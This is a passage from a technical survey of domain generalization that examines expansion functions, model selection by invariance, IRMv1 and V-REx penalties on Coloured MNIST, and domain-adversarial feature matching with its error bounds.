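Ye and colleagues used Office-Home to examine whether real data have a usable expansion function. The dataset contains about 15,500 pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: art, clipart, product shots and ordinary photographs. They trained thousands of ResNet-50 image networks using more than five algorithms and plotted about two million of the networks' features as points. A point's horizontal position shows the feature's variation over the training styles, its vertical position shows the variation over all the styles, including the unseen one, and its colour shows the feature's informativeness. Once the points below the informativeness threshold are removed, an expansion function is a rising curve that starts at the origin and has no point above it.

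### Estimating the distances

At 2048 features per network, two million features correspond to the full output of about a thousand networks.

Ye and colleagues estimate each feature's distributions with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each observed value and adds the bumps into a smooth curve. They use these curves to estimate the total variation distances between the distributions. With three training styles and 65 labels, measuring variation takes 195 comparisons per feature and about 400,000 per network, which their parallel GPU code completes in seconds. Informativeness is an average over 2080 pairs of labels.

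These estimates are noisy because each kind of object has only about 60 pictures in each style. With a standard bump width, two samples of that size from the same Gaussian distribution produce curves roughly 0.1 apart, and taking the maximum over 65 labels picks out the largest errors. Measured variation therefore tends to exceed true variation. A feature whose measured variation is still close to zero probably hardly responds to the training pictures at all.

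### Which features break

With no informativeness threshold, some features barely vary across the training styles but vary widely once the unseen style is included. Their points lie high on the plot, close to the vertical axis, so a curve that starts at the origin would have to jump immediately to cover them. These features are uninformative, so a threshold can remove them. At a threshold of about 0.15, Ye and colleagues could draw an expansion function, and its slope fell as they raised the threshold further.

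Uninformative features that are stable in training can become unstable in a new style, because they may have been stable only by staying inactive. Consider a hypothetical feature that responds only to brush strokes. If the training styles are clipart and the two kinds of photograph, it stays near zero for every picture, so its variation and informativeness are both about zero. Paintings then activate it, and its variation can rise to almost 1. *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization* (2021) describes a similar mechanism, in which test pictures activate neurons that were inactive during training, causing misclassifications. An informative feature with low variation must respond to the objects in much the same way in each training style. This is some evidence that it will do so in another style, but not proof, as the reversed colour rule shows.

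The threshold also removes features that would be useful to a classifier. A feature that is active for every picture of a bicycle and for nothing else separates only the pairs of labels that include bicycles, so its informativeness is 2/65, or about 0.03. An on-off feature has to single out at least six of the 65 kinds of object to reach 0.15. The expansion function at that threshold does not cover perfect detectors of a single kind of object.

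The plot supports the theory less directly than it may seem. Any finite set of points has an expansion function if none of them lies on the vertical axis, because a steep enough curve will cover them all. Deciding whether a function "exists" therefore means judging how the points thin out towards the origin.

Each point also represents a single feature, whereas the theorems require an expansion function that covers weighted sums of features. The plot without a threshold gives reason to doubt that such a function exists for sums, because a feature that is inactive in training but active in the unseen style could have the same effect as $N$ in the mixture $S + 0.1N$.

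### Selecting models by accuracy minus variation

Nobody can draw the curve before deployment, because measuring a feature's variation over all styles takes labelled pictures from the unseen style. Variation over the training styles is available, however, and Ye and colleagues use it to choose among trained networks. The usual method, one of three that *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) reviews, is to pool held-out examples from all training environments and take the model with the highest accuracy on them. Ye and colleagues take the model with the highest value of

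$$\mathrm{Acc}_f - r_0\,\mathcal{V}_f,$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_f$ is this validation accuracy and $\mathcal{V}_f$ is the average training variation of the model's 2048 features. The number $r_0$ sets how much accuracy to give up for a reduction in variation. In principle it depends on the unknown expansion function, so they substitute a ratio of standard deviations:

$$r_0 = \frac{\mathrm{Std}(\mathrm{Acc}_f)}{\mathrm{Std}(\mathcal{V}_f)}.$$

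One standard deviation of variation then counts as much as one standard deviation of accuracy. The ratio includes only models whose validation accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best, because a very large invariance penalty can make a model very inaccurate, and a few such models would distort the ratio.

Suppose the acceptable models have an average accuracy of 0.85 and an average variation of 0.30, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. Then $r_0$ is 0.5, and lowering variation by 0.01 is worth half a percentage point of accuracy. If a tenth of the candidates are instead ruined models with accuracy 0.10 and variation 0.10, $r_0$ rises to about 3.2, and the same reduction in variation would justify giving up more than three percentage points of accuracy.

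Ye and colleagues regard the accuracy cut-off as an implicit informativeness requirement, since accurate models must have informative features. But $r_0$ contains no information about the unseen environment. If the expansion function were linear with slope $k$, the linear bound would imply a penalty on variation proportional to $k$. The estimated $r_0$ depends instead on which models are in the pool, and would be the same for a mild shift and a severe one.

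Averaging also departs from the theory, which uses the supremum over weighted sums. If 20 of the 2048 features had a variation of 1 and the rest had none, the average would be about 0.01, even if the classifier relied on those 20. The average can also be zero when the features change only jointly, as in the four-corner example. It includes uninformative features, which the threshold was introduced to exclude, and a feature with almost no weight in the final classifier counts as much as one that determines the prediction. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) raises a related objection to relying on invariance alone, and proposes that a feature is useful if removing it consistently changes the model's predictions in every environment.

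### How much the rule gained

Ye and colleagues compared the two selection methods on Office-Home, PACS and VLCS. PACS contains seven kinds of object in art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, and VLCS combines four photograph collections. The researchers left out each environment in turn and trained 200 models on the other three, using ordinary training and four algorithms designed for new environments. The table shows percentage accuracy in the environment left out.

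| Benchmark | Selected by validation accuracy | Selected by accuracy minus variation | Change in each unseen environment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91 | 86.57 | art +3.52, cartoon +1.32, photo +0.66, sketch +1.14 |
| Office-Home | 67.09 | 68.09 | art +3.91, clipart −0.49, product +0.48, real +0.06 |
| VLCS | 75.69 | 76.32 | Caltech +0.35, LabelMe +2.15, SUN 0, VOC 0 |

The rule chose a better model in nine of the twelve cases, a worse model in one, and the same model in two. Art accounts for nearly all of the improvement on Office-Home, and the two art environments account for more than half of the total improvement over the twelve cases.

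The theory concerns the worst environment, but the headline figures are averages. *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that averages distort evaluations of methods meant to minimise the worst error. Clipart is the hardest environment in Office-Home and the only one where the rule did worse than validation accuracy.

Ye and colleagues give no error margins for these comparisons. *Fishr* (2021) reports standard errors of 0.3 to 0.7 points for ordinary training in the individual Office-Home styles. It also reports an Office-Home average of 66.4% for ordinary training and 68.4% for CORAL, an algorithm that aligns feature covariances across environments. A one-point gain is therefore about half the gain from replacing ordinary training with CORAL, which was among the algorithms in the pool. The results suggest that low variation is a useful secondary criterion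 on these benchmarks, but they are weak evidence for the theory behind it because the rule departs so far from the theorems.

### Later selection rules

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, trained about 12,000 models by ordinary training on PACS, VLCS and rotated digits. Validation accuracy predicted accuracy in unseen environments well, but models with the same validation accuracy still differed considerably there, which leaves room for a second criterion. They also tested an older theory, which bounds the error in a new environment by the training error plus a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two environments apart. This measure predicted poorly, and some models generalised well even though their features clearly distinguished the environments. Other measures, including one of the distance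 between average features, did better, but they require unlabelled examples from the new environment.

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, validate using only the training environments and add a measure of feature differences to the validation loss. They motivate this with a theorem about the smallest possible discrepancy between seen and unseen environments among representations whose classification loss is at most $\Delta$. This minimum never increases as $\Delta$ grows and is convex in $\Delta$. They conclude that no model can minimise both loss and discrepancy. The theorem does not imply this, because a constant function also never increases and is convex. If the stable features are fully informative, one representation may achieve both minima.

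Their rule weights the classification loss at 0.8 and the discrepancy at 0.2. It considers only models between the 5th and 50th percentiles of validation loss, which excludes the most accurate models as well as the poor ones. Compared with selection by validation accuracy, it found better models for seven of twelve training algorithms on PACS, but accuracy averaged over the twelve fell from 84.4% to 84.0% because three of them lost between 2.6 and 4.4 points. On VLCS, it found better models for eight of the twelve, and the average rose from 78.0% to 78.5%.

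A selection rule can also use the invariance penalty from a model's training. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, multiply the ordinary loss and each invariance loss by a preference weight and favour models whose products are nearly equal. In their results, a strong preference for invariance lowered accuracy in some environments. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, they applied the rule to models trained with a practical version of invariant risk minimisation. Accuracy at the worst location rose from 35.6% to 37.0%, but the average over the four fell from 44.9% to 41.1%. On a version of the coloured-digit benchmark, accuracy in the environment where the colour relation reverses rose from 9.9% to 24.2%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy in the other two environments fell by 4.9 and 7.8 points.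 Their PACS comparison also used labelled validation data from the test environment, which a modeller would not have.

In *TopoGeoScore*, Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026) link neighbouring examples of each class into a graph and score how regular and connected these graphs are, without comparing environments. They set the score's weights so that it stays nearly constant when they rotate the features or add mild noise, and worsens when they shuffle the labels. They report near-optimal choices in their main tests. The method can be used with a single training environment, but a regular class structure could just as well come from an unstable feature such as background colour.

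Another approach is to compare accuracies instead of features, by training on all but one of the training environments, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each environment. This resembles the real task more closely than pooled validation does, but it is not reliably better. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026), selecting models by their accuracy on a held-out training environment missed many of the models that did best in the test environment.

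*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tests this approach more strictly. Zaveri's rule starts with 64 hyperparameter settings, keeps the 16 with the best pooled validation accuracy, and chooses the one with the highest mean minus standard deviation of accuracy over the held-out training environments. Zaveri developed the rule on VLCS and Office-Home, then fixed it before testing on TerraIncognita and on SVIRO, a benchmark of vehicle interiors. This order matters because a rule adjusted on a benchmark may work only there. Ye and colleagues report that they found the simple average of variations sufficient in practice. If they judged this on the same three benchmarks, their reported gains are somewhat optimistic.

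Over the 14 unseen environments in the two new benchmarks, Zaveri's rule improved accuracy by 0.097 percentage points (95% interval −0.685 to 0.960). It did better than pooled validation in five environments and worse in nine. Yet in all 14, the setting it chose had a higher mean-minus-deviation score than pooled validation's choice, so the rule did find models more consistent across the training environments.

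The development data help explain why improvement is difficult. On Office-Home, the rank correlation between pooled validation accuracy and accuracy in the unseen style was already 0.941 over the 64 settings. The mean-minus-deviation score raised it to 0.969, but lowered it from 0.806 to 0.524 on VLCS. Over both benchmarks, pooled validation chose settings that were on average only 0.94 points below the best available. Random variation in training is at least as large as that gap. When Zaveri retrained the same setting with different random seeds, the median standard deviation of accuracy in the unseen environment was 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO.

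## Coloured digits and the weight of an invariance penalty

On Office-Home, models with high validation accuracy also tend to do well in an unseen style. But on a benchmark called Coloured MNIST, Ye and colleagues found that models with higher validation accuracy did worse in the unseen environment. Arjovsky and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the feature that best predicts the label in training fails in the test. A method therefore has to give up training accuracy to succeed.

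### How the benchmark works

MNIST is a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. In the coloured version, digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other. A random quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even perfect recognition of the shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green. The colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

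Colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of examples across the two training environments combined, while shape does so for 75% of examples in every environment. A model that minimises training error should therefore follow colour whenever the two disagree. Its accuracy will then fall from 85% in training to 10% in the test, while a model that uses only shape will stay at 75%.

The benchmark is simple enough to have an exact expansion function. Let $q_e$ be the probability that colour contradicts the label in environment $e$. Among images with a given label, a share $1-q_e$ have the matching colour and a share $q_e$ have the other one. Within each of these two groups, the images have the same distribution in every environment. If a feature has density $p$ in the first group and $p'$ in the second, its density in environment $e$ is $(1-q_e)p + q_e p'$. The total variation distance between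 two environments is then

$$|q_e - q_{e'}| \cdot \mathrm{TV}(p, p').$$

The second factor is the same for every pair of environments. The largest difference in $q$ is 0.1 over the training environments and 0.8 over all three, so every feature's variation grows by a factor of 8, and $s(x)=8x$ is an expansion function. A feature that records only colour has $\mathrm{TV}(p,p')=1$, so its variation rises from 0.1 to 0.8, while a feature that records only shape has zero variation in both cases.

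This function covers every possible feature, so no informativeness threshold is needed. A threshold could also exclude the stable feature, as in the two-feature example, because in training colour has an informativeness of 0.6 and the best shape feature has only 0.5.

The same reasoning gives the test error of any fixed classifier. Its expected error is a linear function of $q_e$, and therefore

$$R^{0.9} = R^{0.2} + 7\,(R^{0.2} - R^{0.1}),$$

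where the superscripts are values of $q_e$. For a classifier that follows colour, this is $0.2 + 7 \times 0.1 = 0.9$. A classifier with equal expected errors in the two training environments has the same error in the test. The benchmark thus suits methods that penalise differences in error.

### Two penalties

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation $h$ on which one classifier $g$ is optimal in every training environment:

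$$\min_{g,h} \sum_e R^e(g\circ h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g \in \arg\min_{g'} R^e(g'\circ h)\ \text{for every } e.$$

This is hard to solve because each constraint is itself a minimisation problem. The practical version, IRMv1, treats the model's output as a single score $f$ and multiplies it by a number $w$. If changing $w$ slightly from 1 would lower the error in some environment, the score is not optimal there. IRMv1 penalises the squared derivative:

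$$\min_f \sum_e \left[ R^e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between low error and invariance.

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise unequal errors instead. Their method V-REx minimises

$$\sum_e R^e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big).$$

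With $\beta=0$ this is ordinary training, and as $\beta$ grows the errors must become equal. Sometimes the quickest way to equalize them is to do worse in the easier environment. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that this is counterintuitive, but the formula for $R^{0.9}$ shows why it can help.

### From zero to a very large weight

The effect of the penalty weight can be calculated exactly in a simplified version of Coloured MNIST. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce each image to two numbers, shape $S$ and colour $C$, each plus or minus 1, like the label $Y$. Let the score be $f = k_S S + k_C C$ and the loss $\frac12(f-Y)^2$. The two training errors differ by $0.1\,k_C(2-k_S)$, and their variance is a quarter of the square of this difference. The table shows the values of $k_S$ and $k_C$ that minimise the V-REx objective.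 The two accuracy columns are for predictions made from the sign of the score.

| $\beta$ | Shape weight | Colour weight | Average training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.218 | 0.985 | 85% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.222 | 0.855 | 85% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.248 | 0.650 | 75% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.336 | 0.426 | 75% | 75% |
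| Limit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 75% | 75% |

As $\beta$ increases, the loss changes gradually but accuracy jumps. At $\beta=62.5$ the weights on shape and colour both equal 0.4. Above that value the model follows shape whenever the two disagree, so training accuracy falls by 10 points and test accuracy rises by 65. Colour still affects the model's confidence. At $\beta=100$ the model classifies 75% of the test images correctly, but its test loss is 0.650, worse than the 0.5 obtained by always outputting zero.

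Because V-REx squares the difference between errors, small differences add almost nothing to the penalty, and the colour weight reaches zero only in the limit as the penalty weight grows. Krueger and colleagues also describe a minimax version that, for two environments, penalises the absolute difference. This version minimises the largest weighted combination of the training errors, using coefficients that sum to 1 but may be negative. Coefficients of 4 and −3 reproduce an environment in which colour is right half the time, since $4\times0.2-3\times0.1=0.5$. When this environment is included, the best score in the two-number model ignores colour.

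Lai and Wang (2024) propose a similar change to IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*. They interpret the IRM penalty as a squared form of total variation. Total variation here measures how much the error changes with the classifier, not the distance between two distributions. They replace the squared form with an absolute one and report competitive results on several benchmarks.

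No penalty weight in the table reduces the model's use of shape. The coefficient on shape rises from 0.29 to 0.50 because the model has to rely on shape more as colour disappears. If a trained network loses shape under a strong penalty, the cause must be something the two-number model leaves out, such as the path of training or the limited number of examples.

### Why training starts with a low weight

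A model that always outputs zero also satisfies IRMv1's condition, since rescaling zero changes nothing. In the two-number model, only two scores, $0.5S$ and zero, have zero penalty in both training environments. $0.5S$ has the lower loss, so it is the better solution for any $\lambda$, but training may not reach it. Suppose $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the colour weight stays at zero and the shape weight increases from 0 to 0.5. The objective starts at 1, rises to about 79 halfway and then falls to 0.75. When $\lambda$ is this large, there is also a local minimum very close to the zero model, where gradient descent can get stuck.

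Krueger and colleagues observed this problem in neural networks under both penalties. If they raised the penalty weight too early, the network learned a constant prediction and then made little progress. The two-number model explains this for IRMv1 but not for V-REx, whose penalty is zero for any shape weight once the model stops using colour. But a real network does not start with separate shape and colour features, and a penalty on early features that mix the two probably holds back both.

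Raising the weight too late also fails. A large network can eventually memorise its training examples, including the wrong labels. Its training error is then near zero in every environment, so the errors are nearly equal and neither penalty has much effect. Krueger and colleagues found that ordinary training, if it ran long enough, minimised both penalties even though neither was in the objective.

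In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the best time to raise the penalty weight was after about 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. By then, a network under ordinary training had long since reached about 85% accuracy in training and 15% in the test. Its accuracy on grey digits was still improving, so it was still learning shape even though colour determined most of its predictions. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the weight when the gap between training and validation accuracy starts to widen, which requires no test data. They inferred this rule from their Coloured MNIST runs and note that it needs testing on another task.

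### Published accuracies

The following are historical results from 2019 and 2020, as Krueger and colleagues report them. Group DRO minimises the worst training error.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
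| Best possible use of shape alone | 75% | 75% |

With ordinary training, the network exceeds 85% accuracy on the training data, which is more than colour or shape allows, so it must have memorised some examples. Group DRO barely helps because it only interpolates between the training environments. Both penalties bring test accuracy close to that of a network trained without colour.

These figures show what the penalties can achieve with a well-chosen weight and schedule, but not that a modeller could find those settings. Krueger and colleagues note that some of the results come from tuning on the test set. When they followed the DomainBed evaluation suite and selected models by validation accuracy in the training environments, the advantage disappeared. On DomainBed's version of Coloured MNIST, average accuracy was 52.0% for ordinary training, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx.

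In the two-number model, choosing the penalty weight by validation accuracy always gives a value below 62.5, where colour still determines the decision. Ye and colleagues' criterion, accuracy minus $r_0$ times variation, could do better. Following colour gives an accuracy of 0.85 and a variation of 0.1, while following shape gives 0.75 and 0, so shape scores higher if $r_0$ is above 1. Ye and colleagues found that lower variation went with higher test accuracy on this benchmark.

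Good settings can also be rare. Krueger and colleagues made the training environments differ further in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour, and tried 340 random settings for each degree of difference. When the environments differed strongly, no setting of IRMv1 beat guessing. V-REx beat it in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in the three variants.

### When the penalty keeps the wrong feature

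IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling a score would help, which is a weaker condition than IRM's. Kamath and colleagues found a case where this matters. Shape now predicts the label 90% of the time, and colour 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. With squared loss, the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is

$$k_S^2 + k_C^2 - 0.8k_S + (1-2q_e)\,k_C\,(1.6k_S - 1).$$

Only the last term depends on the environment, and it vanishes when $k_S = 0.625$. Setting $k_C = 0.331$ then makes the rest zero. This score uses colour and has zero penalty for every value of $q_e$, so adding training environments cannot rule it out.

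IRMv1 selects this score because its training losses are 0.15 and 0.17, compared with 0.18 for shape alone. In a test environment where colour is right 10% of the time, its loss rises to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training, while shape alone stays at 0.18. Full IRM would exclude the score because, when shape and colour disagree, the expected label for a given score depends on how reliable colour is in that environment.

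In this example, the harm is limited to the models' confidence, since all three make the same decisions and misclassify 10% of the examples in every environment. With squared loss, the misleading solution exists only if shape predicts the label at least 85.4% of the time, so it does not arise in the original benchmark.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports neural network results that fit this pattern. In a version of Coloured MNIST where shape is a much better predictor, a reference model without access to colour has a test loss of 0.24. When trained with an augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training, IRMv1 reaches 0.47 and the paper's alternative, MRI-v1, reaches 0.29. With a plain penalty, IRMv1's training and test losses both end at 0.69, the same as a constant 50% forecast, so here the penalty has removed shape along with colour.

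V-REx has a different weakness, which is that it can penalise a stable feature whose error varies between environments. Krueger and colleagues analyse a regression in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. In the simplest case, $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$ and $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$. Suppose only the noise in $Y$ differs between the training environments. The best prediction from $X_1$ is then the same in every environment, but its error varies. If $X_2$ itself is the prediction, the error is the noise in $X_2$, which is equal in all the environments. A very large $\beta$ therefore makes V-REx discard the cause and keep the effect, and the model will fail if the relation between $Y$ and $X_2$ later changes. IRM does better on such problems because it allows the amount of noise to vary.

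Coloured MNIST avoids this difficulty because 25% of the labels are wrong in every environment. If 25% were wrong in one training environment and 15% in the other, V-REx would penalise a model for using shape alone.

### Adding an information bottleneck

Both penalties also fail when the stable feature completely determines the label. In the example from Ahuja and colleagues described earlier, the classifier with weight 2 on the stable feature and weight 1 on the unstable feature makes no training errors. It is optimal in every training environment, so an invariance condition based on classification error cannot exclude it.

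Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, a constraint that favours representations carrying less information. In this example, the stable feature takes two equally common values, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the unstable feature agrees with it 90% of the time, the weighted sum of the two takes four values and has an entropy of about 1.47 bits. Both the stable feature and the sum allow perfect training predictions, so the constraint selects the stable feature, which has lower entropy. The unstable feature alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, but using it would cause training errors.

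"Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" proves that combining invariance with a form of the information bottleneck constraint addresses key failures of invariant risk minimization (IRM) when the stable features contain all the information about the label. The combination also keeps IRM's earlier successes when those features are only partially informative. The result requires restrictions on how environments may differ, and these are much stronger for linear classification than for linear regression.

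If two different stable features each determine the label, the constraint may lead the model to keep only one, because that takes fewer bits than keeping both. The model then has no other stable feature to use if a new environment obscures the one it kept.

### When error and penalty conflict

Even if the right solution exists, there may be no single penalty weight that selects it. Chen and colleagues consider the Pareto front, the set of models for which neither training loss nor penalty can be reduced without increasing the other. Minimising a weighted sum of the two cannot reach the non-convex parts of the front.

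In a hypothetical example, a colour model has a training loss of 0.22 and a penalty of 0.10, a shape model has 0.38 and 0.05, and a constant model has 0.50 and 0. The shape model's penalty is above zero because of sampling noise. Kamath and colleagues point out that a predictor can be invariant for the full distributions and still fail the invariance condition on a finite sample. The shape model beats the colour model only if $\lambda$ exceeds 3.2 and beats the constant model only if $\lambda$ is below 2.4, so no weight makes it the best of the three. As $\lambda$ increases, the best choice switches directly from the colour model to the constant model at 2.8.

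The conflict can also appear in the gradients. Near the zero model, increasing the shape and colour weights lowers IRMv1's training loss but raises its penalty, so the penalty pulls both weights back towards zero when they are small and positive.

Chen and colleagues' method uses the preference weights described earlier and can reach solutions that a weighted sum misses, but it cannot correct a faulty penalty. They show that the practical version of IRM can remove the desired solution from the Pareto front, in which case no balance of the objectives will recover it.

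### Losing weaker stable features

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, argue that strong penalties remove useful stable features as well as unstable ones, a problem they call over-invariance. They define it as a model keeping only some of the stable features, when those predict the label as well as the full set in training but not in the test. The model therefore doesn't need the remaining stable features to fit the training data.

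Wang and colleagues' synthetic data have eight stable and eight unstable inputs. The stable inputs have a mean of 10 or −10, depending on the label, and standard deviations of 5, 3, 1 and 0.1, with two inputs for each. The unstable inputs match the label 70% of the time in training and 30% in testing. After training a small network with IRMv1 or V-REx, they set all but one group of inputs to zero and measured the size of the network's internal representation. Some groups of stable inputs produced a much weaker response than others.

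This shows uneven use of the stable inputs, but it is weak evidence of harm. An input with mean 10 and standard deviation 0.1 predicts the label almost perfectly, and even one with standard deviation 5 gives the wrong label only about 2% of the time. The inputs are largely redundant, and ordinary training might use them just as unevenly.

Their Coloured MNIST results are more direct evidence, because they also tested the trained networks on grey digits. Ordinary training scored 70.7% on these, V-REx 69.0% and IRM 66.7%. The IRM network scored 65.3% on the coloured test images, only 1.4 points lower than on the grey ones, so most of its shortfall from 75% on the coloured images must come from weaker recognition of shape. The size of this loss is uncertain, because each method was run only five times and IRM's standard deviation was 2.3 points.

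As a remedy, Wang and colleagues add a contrastive loss, which normally makes an image's features similar to those of an altered copy and different from those of other images. The network then has a reason to keep details that distinguish individual examples. (The formula as printed does the opposite and rewards distance between an image and its copy, presumably because of a sign error.) They also set part of the feature vector to zero when computing this loss, to reduce overfitting to unstable cues. The full objective is

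$$\mathcal{L}_{pred} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{il} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{ucl},$$

where the terms are the prediction loss, any invariance penalty and the contrastive loss, and $\beta$ is now the weight of the contrastive loss.

The gains on Coloured MNIST were all smaller than the variation between runs. Test accuracy rose from 65.3% to 66.4% for IRM and from 67.1% to 67.5% for V-REx, and accuracy on grey digits rose by about 0.3 points for each. Colour also helps to tell examples apart, so a contrastive loss could preserve it unless the altered copies change the colour.

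DivIL did better on a version of Coloured MNIST that turns each image into a graph of small patches. It scored 46.3%, compared with 41.4% for CIGA, the graph method whose invariance loss it uses, though DivIL's standard deviation was 11.2 points. IRM with an information bottleneck scored 37.4%. IRM alone scored 19.2% and V-REx 14.9%, both below ordinary training at 25.7%.

Wang and colleagues also trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on sentences from different sources. On one test set, accuracy was 54.4% with ordinary training, 55.0% with IRM and 55.5% with DivIL. On the other, it was 54.7%, 55.5% and 59.2%. Removing the contrastive loss lowered DivIL's score on this second set to 56.6%, and removing the invariance loss lowered it to 57.1%. These scores come from the best of several combinations of weights, so the gain probably looks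 somewhat larger than it is.

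## Matching feature distributions when label proportions differ

IRMv1 and V-REx compare environments through a model's losses. An older family of methods compares the features themselves, training a network until the environment an example came from can't be predicted from its features. The features then have the same distribution in every environment when all labels are pooled, which is the first of the three senses of invariance introduced earlier. If a label is more common in one environment than in another, this kind of invariance limits how well the features can predict the label, and the limit can be calculated exactly.

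### Domain-adversarial training

Researchers developed feature distribution matching for domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled examples from one environment, the source, and unlabelled examples from another, the target. The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues proposed in 2016. A feature extractor $g$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $h$ predicts the label from them. A third network, the discriminator $d$, predicts from the same features whether the example comes from the source or the target.

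Training makes the discriminator as accurate as possible. At the same time, it adjusts the extractor so that the classifier does well on the source and the discriminator does badly:

$$\min_{g,h}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{label}(h\circ g) - \lambda \min_{d}\mathcal{L}_{env}(d\circ g)\Big].$$

When the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0, this is ordinary training on the source. As $\lambda$ grows, features that reveal the environment add more to the loss. If even a very flexible discriminator does no better than chance, the two feature distributions are identical.

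The method's motivation is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, take as their starting point. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be the source and target errors. Leaving out a term for finite samples and absorbing a constant into $D$, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + D + \varepsilon^*.$$

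Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target. $D$ is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers. The last term, usually written $\lambda^*$, is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in the class achieves.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\varepsilon^*$. On the target, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most $D$ higher on the target than on the source. On the source, it is at most the sum of their errors, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

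Domain-adversarial training reduces the first two terms. Nobody can calculate the third without target labels, so users have to assume it is small.

### A perfect match with the wrong labels

Zhao and colleagues give an example where that hope fails. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either environment.

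Now let the extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can separate them. But in the source the label is 1 for features above 1/2, and in the target it is 1 for features below 1/2. Whatever a classifier predicts for a given feature value is right in one environment and wrong in the other, so

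$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T = 1$$

for every classifier. One that makes no source errors gets every target example wrong.

The bound still holds, because the best joint error $\varepsilon^*$ has risen from 0 on the original inputs to 1 on the extracted features. The extractor has destroyed the distinction that made a good joint classifier possible. Zhao and colleagues derive another bound, which replaces $\varepsilon^*$ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. This makes the problem easier to see, but the new term, like $\varepsilon^*$, requires target labels to compute.

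An extractor that maps each target input $x$ to $2-x$ instead of $x-1$ would have worked, because the features match just as well and, in both environments, the label is 1 when the feature is above 1/2. A learner without target labels has no reason to prefer one extractor to the other.

Both environments in this example have equal numbers of the two labels, so a good match between their feature distributions exists, but training may not find it. When the label proportions differ, every perfect match causes errors.

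### The smallest possible joint error

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute it for two distributions, take their average, measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each distribution from that average, and take the mean of the two results. In bits, it lies between 0 and 1. Its square root, $d_{JS}$, obeys the triangle inequality, so for the labels $Y$ and predictions $\hat Y$ in the two environments,

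$$d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) \le d_{JS}(Y_S,\hat Y_S) + d_{JS}(\hat Y_S,\hat Y_T) + d_{JS}(\hat Y_T,Y_T).$$

The classifier computes its predictions from the features $Z$, and processing two distributions in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart. The middle term is therefore at most $d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)$. With two labels, each outer term is at most the square root of the error in that environment. Since $\sqrt a+\sqrt b \le \sqrt{2(a+b)}$, it follows that

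$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T \ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2$$

whenever the labels differ at least as much as the features do.

If 30% of examples are positive in one environment and 70% in the other, the divergence between the label distributions is 0.119 bits. With perfectly matched features, the errors in the two environments must therefore add up to at least 0.059.

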